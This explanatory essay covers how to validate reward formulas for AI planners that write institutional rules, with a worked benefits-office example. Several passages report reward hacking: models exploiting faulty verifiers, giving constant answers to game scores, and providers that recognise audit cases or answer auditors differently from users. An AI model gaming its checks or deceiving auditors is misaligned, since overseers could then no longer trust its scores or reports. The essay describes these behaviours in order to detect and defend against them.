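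The distances are still useful for smaller tasks. They can show whether a revised formula differs from the old one, for example after a programmer replaces a total with an average. Several teams could also write formulas independently and see which ones are close together. Gleave and colleagues think a large cluster is more likely to be right, though all the teams could have forgotten the same thing. Neither method was designed for institutions, where participants respond to the rules, and Skalse and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work.

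### Reading the formula as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, don't need a true reward because they treat the written one as evidence about it. They assume that designers choose a formula that works well in the situations they have in mind:

probability of writing *w* ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that *w* produces in those situations)

β is how competent the planner assumes its designers to be. With Bayes' rule, the planner can then work backwards from the written formula to the goals its designers might have had.

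In one example, a designer who never thinks about lava trains a robot on grass and dirt, using a reward formula that has no penalty for lava. A robot that takes the formula literally may drive into lava. But a formula with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the robot can't tell which one the designer meant. If it plans for the worst case among the plausible goals, it goes round the lava. In simulated grids, robots that reasoned this way entered lava much less often.

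A benefit office might test its reward in a town where every applicant has a fixed address. The planner then moves to a city and considers sending all decisions by post, which saves $3 per application. The written reward counts only this saving, but the tests fit equally well with a goal that also subtracts $10 per application for the harm to homeless people who miss their letters. If both goals are equally likely, the change is worth −$2 per application on average and −$7 in the worst case, so a cautious planner would keep the old method or ask before changing it.

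This limits the damage in situations where the designers haven't tested their formula, and it requires them to record which situations they did test, but it doesn't tell them whether the formula is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also fails if none of the goals the planner considers is close to the true one. For example, if none of those goals includes dignity, the planner can't infer that its designers care about it.

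### Measures kept out of training

Once the planner has produced some rules, designers can score them on measures it never trained on. Koster and colleagues did this in the shared-pool game by recording, besides the Gini, how many players were still receiving offers and how long the pool lasted. The planner had a large lead in surplus but did not lead on every other measure. It kept more players active than the equal and proportional rules did, but not more than the mixed rule. Its pool lasted longer than under the equal and mixed rules, but not longer than under the proportional rule.

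The training score can't replace these checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies models whose reward comes from an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. In its experiments, the share of accepted answers kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. Separate audits were needed to detect the decline, because the same training record was compatible with several different histories of correctness.

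A held-out measure stops being independent once designers use it to choose between planners. If they train 20 planners and pick the one with the best survey result, part of its lead will probably be due to luck, as with the best-scoring of the 200 benefit procedures. Adjusting the reward after each survey makes the problem worse, because the survey then becomes part of the reward.

*PROBE* (2026), which trains a model to find breaches of policy by other AI systems, sets its reward weights using only the training data, never the held-out measure. Designers of an institution could similarly keep a second measure that they look at only once, at the end. If the result is bad, they will be tempted to try again, but they would then need a new measure.

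### Changing the formula on purpose

In a sensitivity test, researchers retrain the planner with different weights, formulas or simulated participants and check whether it still recommends the same rules. If it does, people can stop arguing about the exact weight. If the rules change, as federal payments did when Trott and colleagues gave health four times as much weight, someone with the authority to choose should see both versions.

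Designers need to try many values of the weight, since the rules may stay the same over a wide range and then change abruptly. They also need to repeat each run. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and starting point, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of trouble. If five runs with the same weight produce top tax rates between 30% and 60%, a rise from 40% to 50% after a change of weight is little evidence that the change had an effect.

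To test for a missing measure, the designer has to add or remove whole terms. A designer who isn't sure whether effort matters can train one planner with a reward term for effort and one without, then show people the rules each one produces.

### Reading individual cases

Averages can hide the cases that matter most. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, recommends saving a full record of every attempt, because gaming a score also raises it, and the score alone doesn't show how the model got it.

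Auditors can't read every case, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to read. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), on training robots with predicted rewards, flags a case if the predicted score is at least 0.58, the real result is at most 0.42, and the two differ by at least 0.20. The third condition excludes borderline cases, such as a predicted score of 0.58 and a real result of 0.42. An office could similarly flag files that scored well on its formula but that an experienced officer rated poorly.

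*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a larger operation, with audits of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. The auditors looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that the model was giving one constant answer. They also reconstructed what the three best sessions in each training environment had produced. In an institution, a thousand files closed on the last permitted day would deserve the same attention, as would the ambulance times that clustered at eight minutes.

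Reviewing high scores is a good way to find tricks, but it may miss people whom the rules quietly harm. A large enough random sample can include them. If a rule harms one applicant in 200, a random sample of 100 files has a 61% chance of including none of those harmed, while a sample of 600 has only a 5% chance.

### Trials with new people

Researchers can test the score and the simulation together by running a trial with people whose data did not shape the planner. In the shared-pool study, Koster and colleagues based players' bonuses on a randomly chosen number of rounds, so that players had less reason to take everything near the end. They also asked players about fairness and learned from the answers that players preferred the simple rule.

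Ratings also have weaknesses. People may call a procedure fair because they won, so designers should compare winners with winners and losers with losers. Many people also like being heard even when it changes nothing. A friendly explanation can raise the rating of a bad rule, so it helps to give every group an equally clear one. Designers should also contact people who dropped out, since the rule may have treated them worst.

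Long-term effects are harder to check. The human games in the shared-pool study stopped after 40 rounds, far fewer than the planner averaged in simulation. In an institution, some effects take years to appear, and a three-month trial will miss most of them. For example, people who were refused tell their neighbours not to bother applying, and advisers learn which phrases get a form approved.

### When the institution manages the audit

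An outside auditor may have to rely on answers that the institution supplies. Suppose an auditor sends an office 1,000 test applications, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The office would normally approve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and the law allows a gap of up to ten points. If the office recognises the tests, it can pass by changing ten refusals in the minority group to approvals.

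*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that such audits are fragile. One defence it analyses is to include cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, but its effectiveness depends heavily on where the auditor places them. If 30 known cases are spread over all 1,000 applications, the chance that the office alters at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If all 30 are in the minority group, the chance is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. The office could then refuse 90 more people in the majority group instead, so the auditor needs 30 known cases there too.

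An institution can also behave well during an audit and change its rules afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) calculates how large a gap between groups a company can still create after passing. The size of that gap depends on how many questions the auditor can ask and how much the groups differ in size. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that gives auditors different answers from those it gives users. One possible response is to collect decisions from the users. If a planner rewrites its rules every week, even an honest audit is soon out of date.

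### A worked check for a small benefits office

The hypothetical benefit office from the earlier example has 1,000 applicants a year, 600 of whom qualify, and its $300 reviews wrongly refuse 30 people and wrongly approve 20. Suppose it also decides 60% of files within 30 days, and two officers who see the same file agree 90% of the time. Its designers want a planner to write new procedures and propose this score:

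50 × share decided within 30 days + 30 × (1 − cost per application ÷ $300) + 20 × share of repeated files with the same decision

The current procedure scores 30 + 0 + 18 = 48, while refusing everyone by form letter at $5 each scores 99.5. Checking content validity reveals the formula's main fault, which is that nothing in it depends on whether a decision is right.

The designers start again and count costs in dollars, so that lower is better:

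cost of deciding + $5,000 × wrongful refusals + $2,000 × wrongful approvals + $5 × days that qualified applicants wait

An independent panel re-decides a random sample of files, including approvals, to avoid waiting years for appeals. Qualified applicants currently wait 40 days on average, which adds $120,000 to the total.

The designers then score their list of bad rules, and an officer suggests adding a rule that sends back every incomplete form without a decision. Suppose 200 forms are incomplete, 120 of them from people who qualify, and nobody who gets a form back applies again.

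| Rule | First score (higher is better) | Second version (lower is better) | Third version (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current procedure | 48 | $610,000 | $610,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 99.5 | $3,005,000 | $3,005,000 |
| Approve everyone | 99.5 | $805,000 | $805,000 |
| Toss a coin | 89.5 | $1,905,000 | $1,905,000 |
| Send back incomplete forms | 54 | $488,000 | $1,088,000 |

The second version handles the crude rules well, but it scores sending back forms above the current procedure, because the panel samples only files with a decision, which leaves out returned forms. The third version counts every returned form as a refusal, which adds 120 wrongful refusals to the count.

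One wrongful refusal counts as much as 1,000 days of waiting. If a wrongful approval does less than about $1,490 of harm, approving everyone becomes cheaper than the current procedure. The elected council should discuss this break-even figure before training starts, because it determines whether the office checks anyone at all.

The designers show ten pairs of outcomes to officers and former applicants. Suppose the officers agree with the formula on nine pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.8, but the applicants agree on only seven, which gives 0.4. The applicants' three disagreements all involve a phone call before a refusal, which applicants want and the formula counts only as an expense. Rewarding the planner for calls would encourage pointless calls, so the designers instead require an officer to call before every refusal and record what the applicant says.

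The designers then train the planner five times at each of three values for a wrongful refusal ($2,500, $5,000 and $10,000). If only the lowest value leads to procedures without a second check, the council can see that dropping the check means accepting that value. Before looking at any results, they also write down their held-out measures, such as how many people abandon an application and how many hours applicants spend on forms. Officers read the files that score best under the new procedures, along with a random sample.

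In the trial, the office assigns applications at random to the old or the new procedures, and the panel decides every file again. Six months would give about 150 qualified applicants in each group. The office now wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the new procedures doubled that to 10%, the trial would typically find 15 wrongful refusals instead of 7 or 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The office needs about 430 qualified applicants in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change, and reaching that number would take 17 months. If three similar offices joined, it would take a little over four months.

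Applicants also rate the procedure, and the designers compare ratings from people refused under the old procedures with ratings from people refused under the new ones. The panel keeps checking files after the launch, because the trial can't show whether advisers will learn to game the forms or discouraged people will stop applying. But if the panel checks only 200 files a year, its estimate of 30 wrongful refusals will typically be off by about 11, and a rise to 40 could go unnoticed for several years.
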